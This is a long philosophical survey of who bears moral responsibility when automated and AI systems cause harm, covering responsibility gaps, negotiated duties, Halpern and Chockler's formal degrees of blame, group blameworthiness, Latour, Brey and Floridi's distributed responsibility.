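Full responsibility for a fixed program is harder to accept if it means that nobody else is responsible. In a case from the computer ethicist Gotterbarn, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a programmer wrote software to move an X-ray device up and down a pole. A technician set it to the height of the table without realising that a patient was lying there, and the device crushed the patient. Gotterbarn blames the programmer for thinking only about the pole. Yet if the technician had been told to check the table first and hadn't, he would have been responsible too. As Kiener's example of the car in fog suggests, one person's responsibility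 for a harm needn't reduce anyone else's.

### Duties that people negotiate

The groundsman's duty to check the grass exists only because the council and its staff have come to expect it of him. Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman think such expectations are central to responsibility. In Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017), they describe "responsibility practices", the established ways in which a community understands, judges and distributes responsibility. Soldiers learn from military culture that they must follow orders, and military codes formalize the duty. Elsewhere people disagree about what to expect. When a search engine returns pornography, some blame the person who typed the search, while others blame the engine's designers or the owners of the website.

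After the American military introduced drones, pilots had to learn new skills, commanders changed their strategies, and everyone involved had to work out again who was responsible for what. *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (2013) uses this history to argue that how far people are responsible for robots depends on how they continue to negotiate what the machines should do and what responsibility means.

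Treating responsibility as something people negotiate explains why the same conduct can be negligent in one profession and normal in another. It also creates a difficulty, because the parties to a negotiation are rarely equal. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum observed in the 1990s that software companies used licence agreements to claim ownership of their programs while disclaiming responsibility for how well they worked. If negotiation settled who was responsible, customers who accepted these agreements would have no grounds for complaint.

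Johnson and Noorman avoid the worst of this by insisting that humans are always responsible for what artificial agents do, however people divide the duties. They also want people to negotiate those duties while designers can still change the machine, for instance by adding a recorder that shows what happened before an accident. But they need some way to criticise a practice that everyone has accepted, and the control and knowledge conditions provide one. If a company makes night guards responsible for a robot that they can't switch off, the arrangement is unfair even if all the guards signed it.

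### Taking a risk with an unpredictable machine

Johnson and Noorman reply to Matthias that if a responsibility gap ever appears, it will be because people decided to use machines without knowing how they would behave. On this view, as on Himmelreich's, someone who knowingly uses an unpredictable machine is responsible for taking the risk.

Nyholm gives the example of dangerous equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm. You can't predict or control it, but if you know this and use it anyway, you can be responsible for the harm it does. He concludes that unpredictability isn't enough for a responsibility gap, and that the machine would also have to be an agent in some significant sense. Köhler thinks even agency would make no difference if the machine is the kind of agent a dog is. If there is a five per cent chance that a bystander will get hurt, it doesn't matter whether the danger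 comes from a random device or a dog.

According to Köhler, people mean two different things when they call a machine unpredictable. Sometimes they mean that nobody can tell in advance what it will do at all. This is harmless in a chess program, whose moves surprise its makers but can't hurt anyone. Sending out an armed robot that was equally unpredictable would be reckless, and whoever did so would clearly be responsible for the results. Other times they mean that the machine is reliable, but its makers can't completely rule out harm. Responsibility then depends on how likely and how serious the harm was, and on whether everyone took proper care. If they did, and the risk was low, Köhler would call the harm an accident for which no one is responsible.

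Like Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, he doesn't regard this as a responsibility gap. Their view is easy to accept when a well-tested car skids on a patch of oil. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* describes a harder case, in which everyone does what they can to foresee failures, but the weapon interacts unexpectedly with its surroundings and attacks indiscriminately.

Köhler could answer that the greater the possible harm, the more care people must take, so few officers who use such weapons would be blameless. But some could still be blameless, so this answer wouldn't satisfy anyone who agrees with Sparrow.

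### Using what you cannot explain

Coeckelbergh argues that using an opaque machine can itself be a moral failing, even though ignorance usually makes people less responsible. He starts from Aristotle, who held that a person can act in ignorance by not knowing what instrument they are using. A judge may lengthen a prison sentence because a program rates the defendant as likely to reoffend. She knows what she wants to achieve, but if she has no idea how the program reached its rating, in a sense she doesn't know what she is doing. Coeckelbergh calls this overreliance at best, and possibly a blameworthy attempt to offload responsibility. The judge can hardly plead ignorance if she was free not to use the program.

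His other reason concerns the defendant. Responsible people are responsible *to* someone, and a man sent to prison can reasonably ask the judge why. Coeckelbergh holds that she owes him an answer, and that the program can't give it for her. Technical methods for explaining a program's output are valuable because they help her answer. Kiener also thinks that people owe an account of themselves to those they harm, but Coeckelbergh's demand applies even before the program is used, since a judge who can see that she won't be able to explain her decision has a reason not to use it.

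Requiring someone who uses AI to explain everything would set an impossible standard. Coeckelbergh points out that people never give each other complete explanations, even of their own behaviour. They pick out what the other person wants and needs to know, and we shouldn't demand more from her. The program only has to be transparent enough for her to give that kind of explanation.

How much the user of a program must be able to explain about its output depends on the decision, so the same degree of opacity can be acceptable in a clinic but not in a courtroom. A doctor who recommends a biopsy can tell her patient that the program has found many tumours that doctors missed, and that a biopsy is fairly safe. This explains why she trusts the program, though not which features of the scan led to its result, and most patients would probably be satisfied. A defendant has a better claim to know what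 counted against him, because he may want to dispute it, and he has nothing to dispute if the judge can only say that the program is usually right.

In some uses of automation, nobody has time to give or consider reasons. Automated trading programs make so many decisions so quickly that any question about a particular trade comes too late. Coeckelbergh suggests that society should consider whether to allow so much automation in trading. The users can explain why they started the program, but this is an inadequate explanation if its trades raise food prices for people who have never heard of those users.

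### A carer without a choice, and an agency without the facts

Both answers trace responsibility to someone's choice to use the machine, so they depend on that choice being free and informed. For example, a home carer's employer requires her to use a lifting robot that sometimes jolts. She has complained, but she can't lift her client alone, and she will lose her job if she refuses to use the robot. One morning it jolts and drops him, and he breaks his hip.

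The control condition excuses the carer for knowingly taking a risk with a machine that she couldn't predict, because she had no acceptable alternative. The choice that matters was her employer's. But her excuse covers only what she couldn't change. If she left the room during the lift, or ignored a slower setting that would have made the jolt harmless, she is to blame for that. Her excuse is also weaker if she would have lost only an hour's pay by refusing, rather than her job, or if she had reason to think that the robot might kill someone. People will disagree about how much she should have been willing to give up, and the context-dependent approach has no formula for deciding it.

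Now suppose the employer is a small care agency that bought the robot because the maker advertised that it had never dropped anyone in trials, leaving out the trials in which it had. The agency chose freely but didn't know the robot had dropped people, so most of the responsibility passes to the maker. Johnson and Noorman cite a set of rules for people who develop and use computing technology, one of which is not to deceive users about a product or its foreseeable effects. The agency gets part of the responsibility back if it should have known about the risk, for instance because the carer had already reported two near misses.

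Words can mislead people even when no one lies. Johnson and Noorman warn that "autonomous" may describe a drone that takes off, lands and navigates by itself in normal conditions but still needs an operator to watch it in unusual ones. An operator who takes the word at face value may stop watching. The same worry applies to Tesla's claim that its customers are always in control. The claim is fair for drivers who understood what the autopilot might fail to detect, but much less fair for those who relied on what its name implied.

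Coeckelbergh mentions people who don't know they are using AI, because it runs in the background of an app. They can't knowingly take a risk with AI they have never noticed. If anyone took that risk, it was whoever put the AI in the app without telling them.

### Describing the situation

de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, objects that Nyholm's five questions can point to different people. One person may be able to stop a car while another can update its software, a third is best placed to observe it, and a fourth decides how it should drive. If its owner sends it to the grocery store, and it crashes on a route that the manufacturer's software chose, we can describe the journey as the owner's shopping trip or as the manufacturer's driving service. The first description puts the owner in charge and the second the manufacturer.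 They aren't collaborating with each other, so we can't simply hold them jointly responsible. De Jong adds that if many people each receive a little blame, it may not add up to an amount that fits the harm.

The choice of description matters even more because the people involved have a stake in it. A manufacturer will prefer an account that begins a few seconds before the crash, when the nearest human failed to react. The victim's lawyer may prefer one that begins two years earlier, at a meeting where the company decided to cut back on testing.

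This objection can be partly answered. The owner decided to go shopping and the manufacturer decided how the car would drive, so each can be responsible for something different. We can then ask which decision made the crash more likely. Driving to the store was no more dangerous than driving anywhere else, so the owner's decision hardly matters unless something was unusual about the trip, such as a blizzard. Some descriptions are also better than others. A description that omits the cut in testing is incomplete if the missing tests would have revealed the fault, regardless of who benefits from the omission.

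It is harder to say when a description is complete. Coeckelbergh stresses that a program can have a long history, in which some people collect data, others sell or analyse it, and a series of developers add code that later developers don't fully understand. An investigator can reasonably stop tracing this history when looking at earlier decisions no longer helps her work out who could have foreseen and prevented the harm. If nobody kept records, she may have to stop much sooner, and she should then admit that she doesn't know who was responsible instead of blaming the last person she could identify.

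### Situations that other people made

Critics can also object that examining how someone acted in a situation takes the situation for granted. The carer had no choice because the agency that employs her had made using the robot a condition of her job. The agency may have done so because the local authority pays for only one carer per visit, although lifting the client safely without a robot would take two carers.

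Someone judging case by case can trace responsibility further back, because the agency was also in a situation, and so was the official who set the rate of pay. If the official knew that agencies would respond by buying unreliable robots, and could have paid for a second carer, he is responsible too. Johnson and Noorman encourage this kind of inquiry. In discussing a hospital robot that lets doctors attend patients remotely, they look beyond the operator to the engineers who had to test it, the managers who must train the staff, and the buyers who had to make sure it wouldn't interfere with the hospital's other procedures. They warn that people who regard the robot as mere equipment tend to overlook everyone except its operators and users.

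This reply works as long as each step leads to someone who made a real choice and could foresee roughly what would follow. It also keeps the inquiry from excusing everyone, since an employer who had other options can't blame the authority's rates. But sometimes no single decision created the situation. The rate may have fallen behind costs over twenty years of budgets, each defensible when the council passed it, while dozens of agencies bought robots because their competitors had. There may then be no one involved who could have foreseen that a client would break his hip.

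## Measuring a person's share in a particular case

The parks manager was more responsible than the groundsman, and some computer scientists have tried to calculate how large such differences are. Their methods suit the context-dependent approach because they start from a single event and compare it with what would have happened if one person had acted differently.

### Causes in a model

The usual test for whether something caused a harm is whether the harm would have happened without it. This test fails when two things happen and either alone would have been enough. If lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, the forest would still have burned if only one of them had occurred, so by this test neither caused the fire.

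Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* avoids this result by first describing the situation in a causal model, which consists of variables, equations and a setting. The variables stand for things that could have been different, such as whether lightning struck (1 for yes, 0 for no), whether the arsonist dropped a match, and whether the forest burned. The equations describe how some variables depend on others. In a dry forest, the fire variable is 1 if either the lightning or the match variable is 1. In a wet forest, it might be 1 only if both are. The setting is the background we take as given, such as the weather and whatever led the arsonist to act.

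To find what would have happened if the arsonist had kept his match, we set the match variable to 0 and leave the other equations unchanged. Halpern and Pearl count an event as a cause if the outcome depends on it, either as things were or after some other change. Without the lightning, the fire would have depended on the match, so the match was a cause. The lightning was also a cause, for the same reason.

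Structural definitions of causation restrict which changes we may imagine, because otherwise too many things would count as causes. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock smashes it just before Billy's arrives. If Suzy hadn't thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on Billy's throw, so without the restriction his throw could count as a cause even though his rock never hit the bottle. With the restriction, only Suzy's throw is a cause in a model that has variables for whose rock hit the bottle.

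### Counting the changes

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on her act. If her act wasn't a cause, the degree is 0.

Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No voter could have changed the result alone. But if five of them had voted for the opponent, the result would have been 6 to 5, and any one of the remaining six could have reversed it. So k is 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate instead wins by 6 to 5, k is 0 for everyone in the majority, and each of them has a degree of responsibility of 1.

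The degrees of the six voters in the second election add up to 6, so these degrees aren't shares of a fixed total. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. In Kiener's example of the car in fog, the crash required both Carol's software and Dan's tyres, so each of them has a degree of 1, which fits his view that both are answerable for the whole crash. If either fault had been enough to cause the crash, each would have a degree of only 1/2, although the victims would have just as much reason to want an explanation from both. American courts often side with the victims in such cases, since under a standard principle of tort law, one wrongdoer's responsibility doesn't shrink because another also caused the injury.

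We shouldn't take the exact numbers too seriously. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Halpern says that 1/2^k sometimes matches our intuitions better, which would give each voter in the 11 to 0 election 1/32 instead of 1/6. He also cites psychological evidence that people judge responsibility roughly this way, but that they consider how many different ways there are to make an act critical, as well as the fewest changes needed. If one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch, another adds 100, and the porch collapses because it can hold only 999, both have the same degree of responsibility unless we weight their contributions differently.

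### What people believed beforehand

The degree of responsibility depends on what happened, which people don't know when they act. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a person's degree of blame as her expected degree of responsibility. We list the situations she thought possible before she acted, multiply her degree of responsibility in each by the probability she gave it, and add up the results. In a firing squad of ten, where one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which, the marksman who fires them has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

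We can also calculate the degree of blame from the beliefs a person should have had. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and her patient dies. If she had never heard of the danger, her degree of blame is 0 according to her own beliefs. If the medical literature describes the danger clearly, we can recalculate using the beliefs of a doctor who had read that literature and checked the patient's blood pressure, and her degree of blame is then high. This matches the knowledge condition, but the formula doesn't specify which beliefs to use.

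A similar calculation helps after a harm has occurred if nobody can find out what caused it. Joe sprays his cornfield with an insecticide that raises his neighbours' chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and his neighbour Glenn catches one. Glenn may have caught it anyway, but a third of such colds are due to the spraying, so Joe's degree of blame is 1/3. If a cold costs Glenn $300 in discomfort and lost work, Chockler and Halpern put the damage due to Joe at $100. Similarly, if missed tumours rise by half after a hospital starts using an opaque tool, and nothing else has changed, a third of the misses are due to the tool, even if no one can tell which ones.

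### One scan and five thousand

Suppose a hospital's scan-reading tool misses the tumour in one of every 1,000 scans that contain one. A doctor who knows this error rate relies on the tool for one such scan, though she would have caught any tumour it misses by reading the scan herself. If the tool misses the tumour, her degree of responsibility for the miss is 1, because her own reading would have prevented it. If the tool finds the tumour, there is no miss to be responsible for. Her degree of blame is therefore 0.001 × 1, or 0.001. It would be lower still if we allowed for her not knowing whether the scan contained a tumour.

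Suppose a manager tells all the doctors to rely on the tool, and this policy covers 5,000 scans that contain tumours. The probability that the tool catches every tumour is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%, so at least one miss is 99.3% likely. Without the policy, the doctors would have read the scans themselves and missed nothing. The manager's degree of blame for at least one miss is therefore about 0.993.

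The overall result of a policy can be predictable even when a single use of the machine is unpredictable. Matthias is right about particular cases, but the manager was deciding on 5,000 of them and should have expected about five misses.

The manager's figure is higher because we asked about a different outcome, not because he is more senior. His degree of blame for missing any particular patient's tumour is also 0.001. A doctor who freely chose to rely on the tool for 5,000 tumours over her career would have a degree of blame of 0.993 for at least one miss among her patients. "At least one miss" is also a crude way to compare policies, because if the policy covered 50,000 such scans, the figure would hardly rise, but about fifty patients would be harmed instead of five.

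The calculation assumes that the tool's errors are independent, so that missing one tumour doesn't make it more likely to miss the next. If the tool instead had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hidden fault that made it miss every tumour, and otherwise made no mistakes, the expected number of misses would still be five. But the probability of at least one miss would be only 0.001, and so would the manager's degree of blame. Real tools are probably somewhere in between, since errors may cluster, for example in images from one old scanner. The more they cluster, the more the policy's outcome depends on chance.

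The calculation also assumes that the manager knew the error rate. If the maker had convinced him that the tool missed only one tumour in a million, his degree of blame according to his own beliefs would be about 0.005.

### Choosing the variables

Something can count as a cause only if the model has a variable for it. As Halpern points out, we can't conclude that smoking caused someone's lung cancer from a model that has no variable for smoking. If we model a missed tumour in the quota hospital using only the tool's output and the radiologist's signature, the quota and the decision to buy the tool become part of the background, and the managers who set the quota and chose to buy the tool have no degree of responsibility.

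Adding a variable can also change the degrees of responsibility of people already in the model. Suppose five doctors rely on the tool under the manager's policy, and it misses one tumour for each of them. If the model includes only the doctors' choices, each doctor's degree of responsibility for at least one tumour being missed is 1/5, because the other four would have had to read their scans before that outcome depended on her. If we add a variable for the policy, one change is enough. Had the manager withdrawn the policy, the other four would have read their scans, and if she had still relied on the tool, the outcome would have depended on her. Each doctor's degree rises to 1/2, and the manager's is 1. A doctor oddly seems more responsible once the model includes the manager who told her what to do, which is another reason not to treat the degrees as shares of blame.

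Including too many variables in a model also causes problems. If a hospital has 100 doctors and the one assigned to a patient forgets to treat him, any of the other 99 could have treated him, so a model with a variable for each doctor makes all 100 causes of his illness. To avoid this, Halpern ranks situations by how normal they are, where "normal" covers what people ought to do as well as what they usually do. He considers only changes that lead to a situation at least as normal as the actual one. It is normal for doctors to treat their own patients and not to treat other doctors' patients, so only the assigned doctor is a cause.

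This brings duties into the calculation, but Halpern admits that it gives the model's builder a lot of freedom. If the managers could persuade us that reading a scan in two minutes is more normal than taking longer, the quota would no longer count as a cause of the missed tumours.

Halpern and Pearl call this dependence on the model "a feature of our model, not a bug". They think people should argue about which model describes the world better, as lawyers already do. This defence is reasonable as long as everyone can see the model. But a manufacturer and a victim will prefer different variables, and a precise figure can hide which ones were chosen. Anyone who presents such a figure in a dispute should say which variables they used and how much the result changes when they add others.

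### Alternatives and costs

A high degree of blame doesn't mean the manager did anything wrong. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternatives. They say President Truman was certainly responsible in part for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that we can't decide whether he acted wrongly without considering what else he could have done.

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner propose a measure that takes alternatives into account. It starts with how much more likely the person's action made the harm than an alternative would have. If the hospital's doctors would also have missed one tumour in 1,000, the policy made a miss no more likely than having them read the scans would have, so the manager's degree of blameworthiness relative to that alternative is 0.

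They also reduce the figure if the alternative was costly, since we wouldn't blame Bob much for failing to save Tom if Bob would have died doing so. They multiply it by (N − c)/N, where c is the extra cost of the alternative and N is a number larger than any of the costs. They repeat this for every alternative and take the highest result. If having perfectly accurate doctors read the scans costs an extra 40 units and N is 100, the manager's 0.993 falls to about 0.6. If N is 1,000, it falls only to about 0.95. Choosing N therefore means deciding how much a hospital should spend to protect its patients, which is probably the moral question people were already arguing about.

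Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat intention separately. Roughly, someone intends an outcome if she would have acted differently had her act made no difference to it. A manager who adopts the tool to save money doesn't intend the misses, because he would have adopted it even if it caused none. Fairness doesn't affect any of these calculations. The figure for at least one miss would be the same even if all the missed tumours were in patients from the poorest part of town.

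### What a group could have prevented

Comparing each person's alternatives separately can make a harm seem almost nobody's fault. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen who share a lake where all the fish will die if at least ten fishermen overfish. Each rightly expects that at least ten others will overfish, so he does too, and the fish die. Nobody could have made much difference alone, so each fisherman's degree of blameworthiness is close to 0, although the group is clearly to blame. The radiologists in the quota hospital may be in a similar position if each knows that a colleague will sign whatever she refuses to.

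Friedenberg and Halpern therefore ask what the group could have prevented and how hard it would have been for the members to coordinate. They then divide the group's blame among the members using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory based on how much each member adds to the groups she could join. The fishermen have a lot of blame to divide if they could easily have agreed on a limit, but very little if no two of them speak the same language.

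In *Responsibility of AI Systems*, Dastani and Yazdanpanah (2022) distinguish event-based models, such as Chockler and Halpern's, from agent-based ones. An event-based model starts from what happened and identifies the events the outcome depended on, while an agent-based model starts from what people or machines could have done, separately or together. In one agent-based model, a group is responsible for an outcome if its members could have prevented it whatever everyone else did, and no smaller group among them could have.

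Dastani and Yazdanpanah give the example of a junction where two automated cars, one blue and one red, drive towards a pedestrian called Alice. A building hides her from the blue car but not from the red one, and the blue car hits her first. In an event-based model, they give each car a degree of responsibility of 1/2, regardless of what information it had. In their agent-based model, responsibility depends on that information. If the red car had warned the blue one and both had kept going, each would be half responsible. If the red car sent no warning, the blue car isn't responsible by itself, because it had no reason to stop. But the two cars may be responsible as a group, because they could have avoided the collision by communicating.

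This comparison is somewhat unfair to event-based models. If we add a variable for which car reached Alice first, the red car's driving is like Billy's throw and has a degree of responsibility of 0. Dastani and Yazdanpanah also object that the beliefs in Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame belong to whoever is assigning responsibility, but Chockler and Halpern explicitly allow the use of the beliefs the agent held before acting.

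One clear advantage of the agent-based approach is that it makes us ask what people could have told each other. Suppose the hospital knows that one of its scanners produces poor images, and the maker knows that the tool often fails on poor images, but neither knows what the other knows. Each has a low degree of blame given its own beliefs. A phone call between them could have prevented the misses, but an event-based model would include that call only if someone thought to add it. Dastani and Yazdanpanah acknowledge that agent-based models still need a better treatment of motives and norms, such as a traffic law requiring cars to stop for pedestrians.

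Considering people as a group helps only if they could have acted together. The hospital and the maker could easily have done so, but the councillors whose budgets gradually left home carers underpaid could not, because some had left office years before others were elected. Under Friedenberg and Halpern's method, there would therefore be very little blame to divide among the councillors.

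## Responsibility spread over a network of people and machines

The councillors are an example of the problem of many hands, the difficulty of finding who is responsible for a harm when many people each contributed a little. Learning machines add more contributors. Amazon once developed a program to rate job applicants, which marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". In *Moral agency without responsibility?*, Fritz, Brandt and colleagues list eight candidates for responsibility when a system like this does harm: the program, the staff who have to use it, their managers, the organisation, the data scientists, the people who supplied the training data, the software engineers, and whoever developed the learning algorithm. Most have an excuse. For instance, the managers don't make the individual decisions, and the engineers couldn't foresee what the program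 would learn.

Some structuralists begin with what the people and machines did together, because they think the search for who is responsible goes wrong when it treats the harm as a set of separate acts.

### Seat belts and speed bumps

The French philosopher and sociologist Bruno Latour did much to popularize this idea. In *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, Latour (1992) describes a morning when he was in a bad mood and decided to break the law by driving without a seat belt. A red light flashed, and then an alarm sounded that was so unpleasant that he put the belt on after twenty seconds. He asks whether the morality was in him or in the car. He then imagines getting a mechanic to disconnect the sensor, and engineers responding with a belt that straps him in whenever he shuts the door. He concludes that he, the car, the engineers and the police together make him behave well.

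Latour suggests judging how much an object contributes by imagining what people would have to do without it. If a university removed its speed bump, which the French call a "sleeping policeman", it might need a police officer in the road day and night. The bump also changes why drivers slow down. In a later chapter, *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, Latour observes that they used to do it for the students' safety and now do it to protect their cars' suspension, although the university's chancellor sees the same slow cars from her window in both cases.

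Latour argues that when a man shoots someone dead, the man and the gun do the killing together, because someone who only wanted to injure an enemy may want to kill him once he is holding a gun. Latour therefore rejects both the slogan of campaigners against gun sales, that guns kill people, and the National Rifle Association's reply that people do. He generalises the argument to all action, saying, for example, that it is an air force that flies, not a bomber. He concludes that everything involved in an action must share responsibility for it.

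Latour's examples don't fully support this conclusion. They show that the gun made a difference and so was causally responsible for the death, but nobody can ask a gun for its reasons or expect it to make amends. The editors who reprinted Latour's essay stress that he isn't saying machines think as people do. We therefore need a way to describe what objects contribute without blaming them.

### Moral factors

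Brey accepts that objects influence how people behave, as a seat-belt alarm does, and that they can affect people without changing anyone's behaviour. For example, a computer network that gives some users extra bandwidth at random is less fair than one that treats everyone alike. But he denies that any of this makes an object a moral agent. On the usual definition, a moral agent can reason and act with right and wrong in mind, is expected by others to behave morally, and is responsible for what it does.

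Brey thinks a concept is good if it draws attention to something important without hiding something else important. Calling objects moral agents draws attention to their influence, but it hides the difference between acting for a reason and merely causing something to happen. Brey doesn't claim that his own definition captures an essence that Latour missed.

Thomas Powers and Deborah Johnson had tried to keep this difference while still calling objects agents. They argued that a speed bump is an agent and a pothole isn't, even though both slow cars down, because designers gave the bump a purpose. Brey replies that the purpose still belongs to the designers and traffic planners. Cars slow down because those people intended them to, and the bump itself has no intentions. We can also argue with a reckless driver or threaten him, but we can only build, alter or dig up a speed bump.

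Brey instead uses the term "moral factor" for any person or thing in an arrangement that helps determine how people behave or how well things turn out. A factor can be positive or negative, and intended or accidental. For safe driving, a speed bump is an intended positive factor, a pothole that slows traffic is an accidental positive one, and oil that someone maliciously pours on the road is an intended negative one.

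Structural ethics is the study of how such factors combine, whether the resulting arrangement is morally good, and how to improve it. For example, to determine whether a city's use of security cameras violates people's privacy, someone has to examine the software, the operators' conduct and the rules they work under. The room where the screens are also matters, because visitors may be able to see them even if the operators behave well.

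When we judge an individual, we usually hope to change her mind, whereas the aim of structural ethics is redesign. Brey thinks each kind of ethics can help the other. To judge how responsible a murderer is, we may need to know that a gun was within reach and that his friends were urging him on. Only people can be responsible for the murder, though the gun is a factor in it.

According to Brey, structural ethics also helps with the problem of many hands, because once we know what each person contributed, we can assign responsibilities accordingly. But he gives no rule for assigning them. An analysis of Amazon's program might show that the engineers, the managers and people who sent in CVs years earlier all contributed to the result, and we would still have to decide which of them should answer for it.

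### Harm from harmless acts

*Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) proposes a rule for harms that result from acts that are each harmless, or so nearly harmless that nobody would object to them.

Suppose a main road is jammed, and a navigation app sends 300 drivers down a quiet lane. There is nothing wrong with driving down the lane, or with suggesting it to a driver. But the 300 cars block the lane, an ambulance gets stuck, and the patient dies.

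Floridi thinks traditional ethics neglects such cases because it focuses on intentions. If Alice means to do one thing and Bob another, and the two together cause a disaster, it doesn't follow that either meant to cause it. He suggests starting with whoever or whatever was affected and asking whether they are better or worse off. In his comparison, ethics can focus on the cook, the cooking or the food, and the food may be bad even if the cook meant well.

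His procedure has five steps:

1. Identify the harm.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
3. Treat every agent in the network as equally and fully responsible, unless there is a reason to make an exception.
4. Change the agents' behaviour to get a better result.
5. Repeat until the result is acceptable.

The procedure doesn't determine which results are acceptable. Floridi points out that it would work just as well for turning a good result into a bad one. He regards it as part of a society's "infraethics", a word he introduced in *Distributed Morality in an Information Society* (2012) for things that are morally neutral in themselves but make it easier for people to act well.

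The third step borrows from back-propagation, the standard way to train a neural network. Data pass forward through layers of simple units to produce an output. If the output is wrong, the training program works backwards from the error and adjusts the connections between units to reduce it. In Floridi's analogy, the units are agents, the input is their circumstances and past choices, and the output is the harm. Responsibility passes back from the harm to all the agents, and laws, codes of conduct and incentives adjust the network.

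The analogy is imperfect because real back-propagation corrects some connections more than others. Suppose a unit multiplies two inputs, 3 and 1, by adjustable weights and adds the results, and the total is too high by 2. The correction to the first weight is usually proportional to 2 × 3 = 6, and the correction to the second to 2 × 1 = 2, so the connection with more influence on the error gets the larger correction. If responsibility were assigned the same way, the company that runs the app would bear more of it than any one driver.

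Floridi's second model is strict liability, which the law applies to damage caused by animals and faulty products. He adapts it to moral responsibility, holding each agent in the network responsible rather than the network itself. This differs from corporate liability, where a company is liable for what its employees do.

He takes the idea of common knowledge from logic. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A public announcement can make a fact common knowledge. If it is common knowledge that everyone in a network will be fully responsible for any harm it causes, people have a reason to take care and to restrain one another, which may prevent the harm.

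### Three cyclists and four boats

Floridi illustrates the procedure with two rulings by the Dutch Supreme Court. Dutch traffic rules allow two cyclists to ride side by side, but not three. In a 1948 case where a third cyclist had joined two others, the court held all three fully responsible, not only the newcomer, because any of them could easily have put things right. In a 1931 case, a fourth boat had tied up next to three others on a river where only three could moor side by side. The court held only the fourth responsible, because the other three would have found it much harder to move.

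These rulings show that courts can assign responsibility for a harm that took several parties to produce, but they don't support holding everyone responsible just for being part of the cause. Every cyclist in the row of three and every boat in the row of four was needed to form the row, yet the court distinguished the cases by how easily each party could have corrected the situation. This test is close to the control condition.

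Floridi more or less accepts this. He suggests that responsibility could vary with people's ability to avoid the harm. In his example, two cyclists are chained together and riding to a locksmith when a third joins them. The chained pair can't separate, so they shouldn't be responsible.

With this change, his view is much closer to the context-dependent approach. An important difference is the burden of proof. Someone judging case by case needs evidence that a person had control and knowledge before holding her responsible, whereas Floridi starts by holding everyone in the network responsible and then makes exceptions. That could matter a great deal to a victim if the manufacturer has all the records.

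### Responsibility without foresight

Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap depends on the premise that people are responsible only for what they can control. Floridi's default rule rejects that premise. Under his rule, it is enough for responsibility that the program suggested the lane and the drivers followed the suggestion, even if nobody predicted that the lane would be blocked or can explain why the program chose it over another.

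This rule handles unpredictability well if people know it in advance. A company that expects to be held responsible for whatever its app causes has a reason to guard against failures it can't yet describe. It might limit the number of cars the app sends down any narrow road, without knowing which road would otherwise cause trouble.

Opacity is harder to overcome, because it affects the second and fourth steps. If nobody can tell whether a hospital's ageing scanner contributed to a missed tumour, we don't know whether the technicians who maintain it belong to the network. Floridi admits that identifying the network may sometimes be impossible. Presuming the technicians responsible until they prove otherwise doesn't help much, since the evidence they would need may not exist.

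We also do not know what to change. The hospital can use trial and error, replacing the scanner and checking whether the tool misses fewer tumours. This is roughly Floridi's fifth step, and it suits mistakes that happen every month. It does not work for a disaster that happens once, because there is no second result to compare.

### Can the machine bear a share?

The navigation program chose the lane, so it may be one of the responsible agents. Floridi includes anything that regulates its own behaviour to some extent, interacts with its surroundings and can learn from those interactions. A program that learns from traffic might qualify, unlike a speed bump. If it does, the third step makes it fully responsible, along with the drivers and the company.

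In a 2004 paper, Floridi and Jeff Sanders had taken a more cautious position, arguing that a machine can be a moral agent, and accountable for harm, without being responsible for it. They use "accountable" in a weaker sense than Porter and colleagues do, to mean that the machine is the source of the harm and a suitable target for correction, not that it deserves blame. In a passage quoted by Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues, Floridi and Sanders say that ethics need not rest on reward and punishment, and can rely on "moral agenthood, accountability, and censure". Censuring the navigation program would presumably mean correcting it or taking it out of service.

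Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues go further and think a machine can be responsible for a task. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating responsibility as a role that society assigns to encourage good behaviour. On this view responsibility comes in degrees, and whoever delegates a task to a machine delegates some responsibility with it. They want engineers to build ethical limits into machines. For example, a trading program would maximise profit only within limits on where the money comes from and where it goes. After an accident, investigators would examine the machine's decisions within those limits as well as the decisions of the people involved.

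They also insist that ultimate responsibility remains with humans, which makes it hard to say what the machine's share amounts to. If the machine's share doesn't reduce the humans' share, then calling the program responsible for choosing safe routes just means that choosing safe routes is its job, and Brey could agree with that. If it does reduce the humans' share, companies have a motive to delegate as much responsibility as they can to their machines.

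In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä argue that robots can't be morally responsible at all. Other philosophers usually pick a capacity that robots lack, such as the capacity to suffer, and engineers reply that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä instead suppose that engineers succeed in building all such capacities, and argue that the robot still wouldn't be responsible because of how it came to have them.

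Hakli and Mäkelä rely here on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann, a philosopher, works twelve hours a day because she has come to value hard work. A colleague works just as hard and has the same values, but only because someone secretly implanted them. Their minds may be alike in every relevant way, yet only Ann is autonomous. Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot is like the colleague, because engineers gave it its values.

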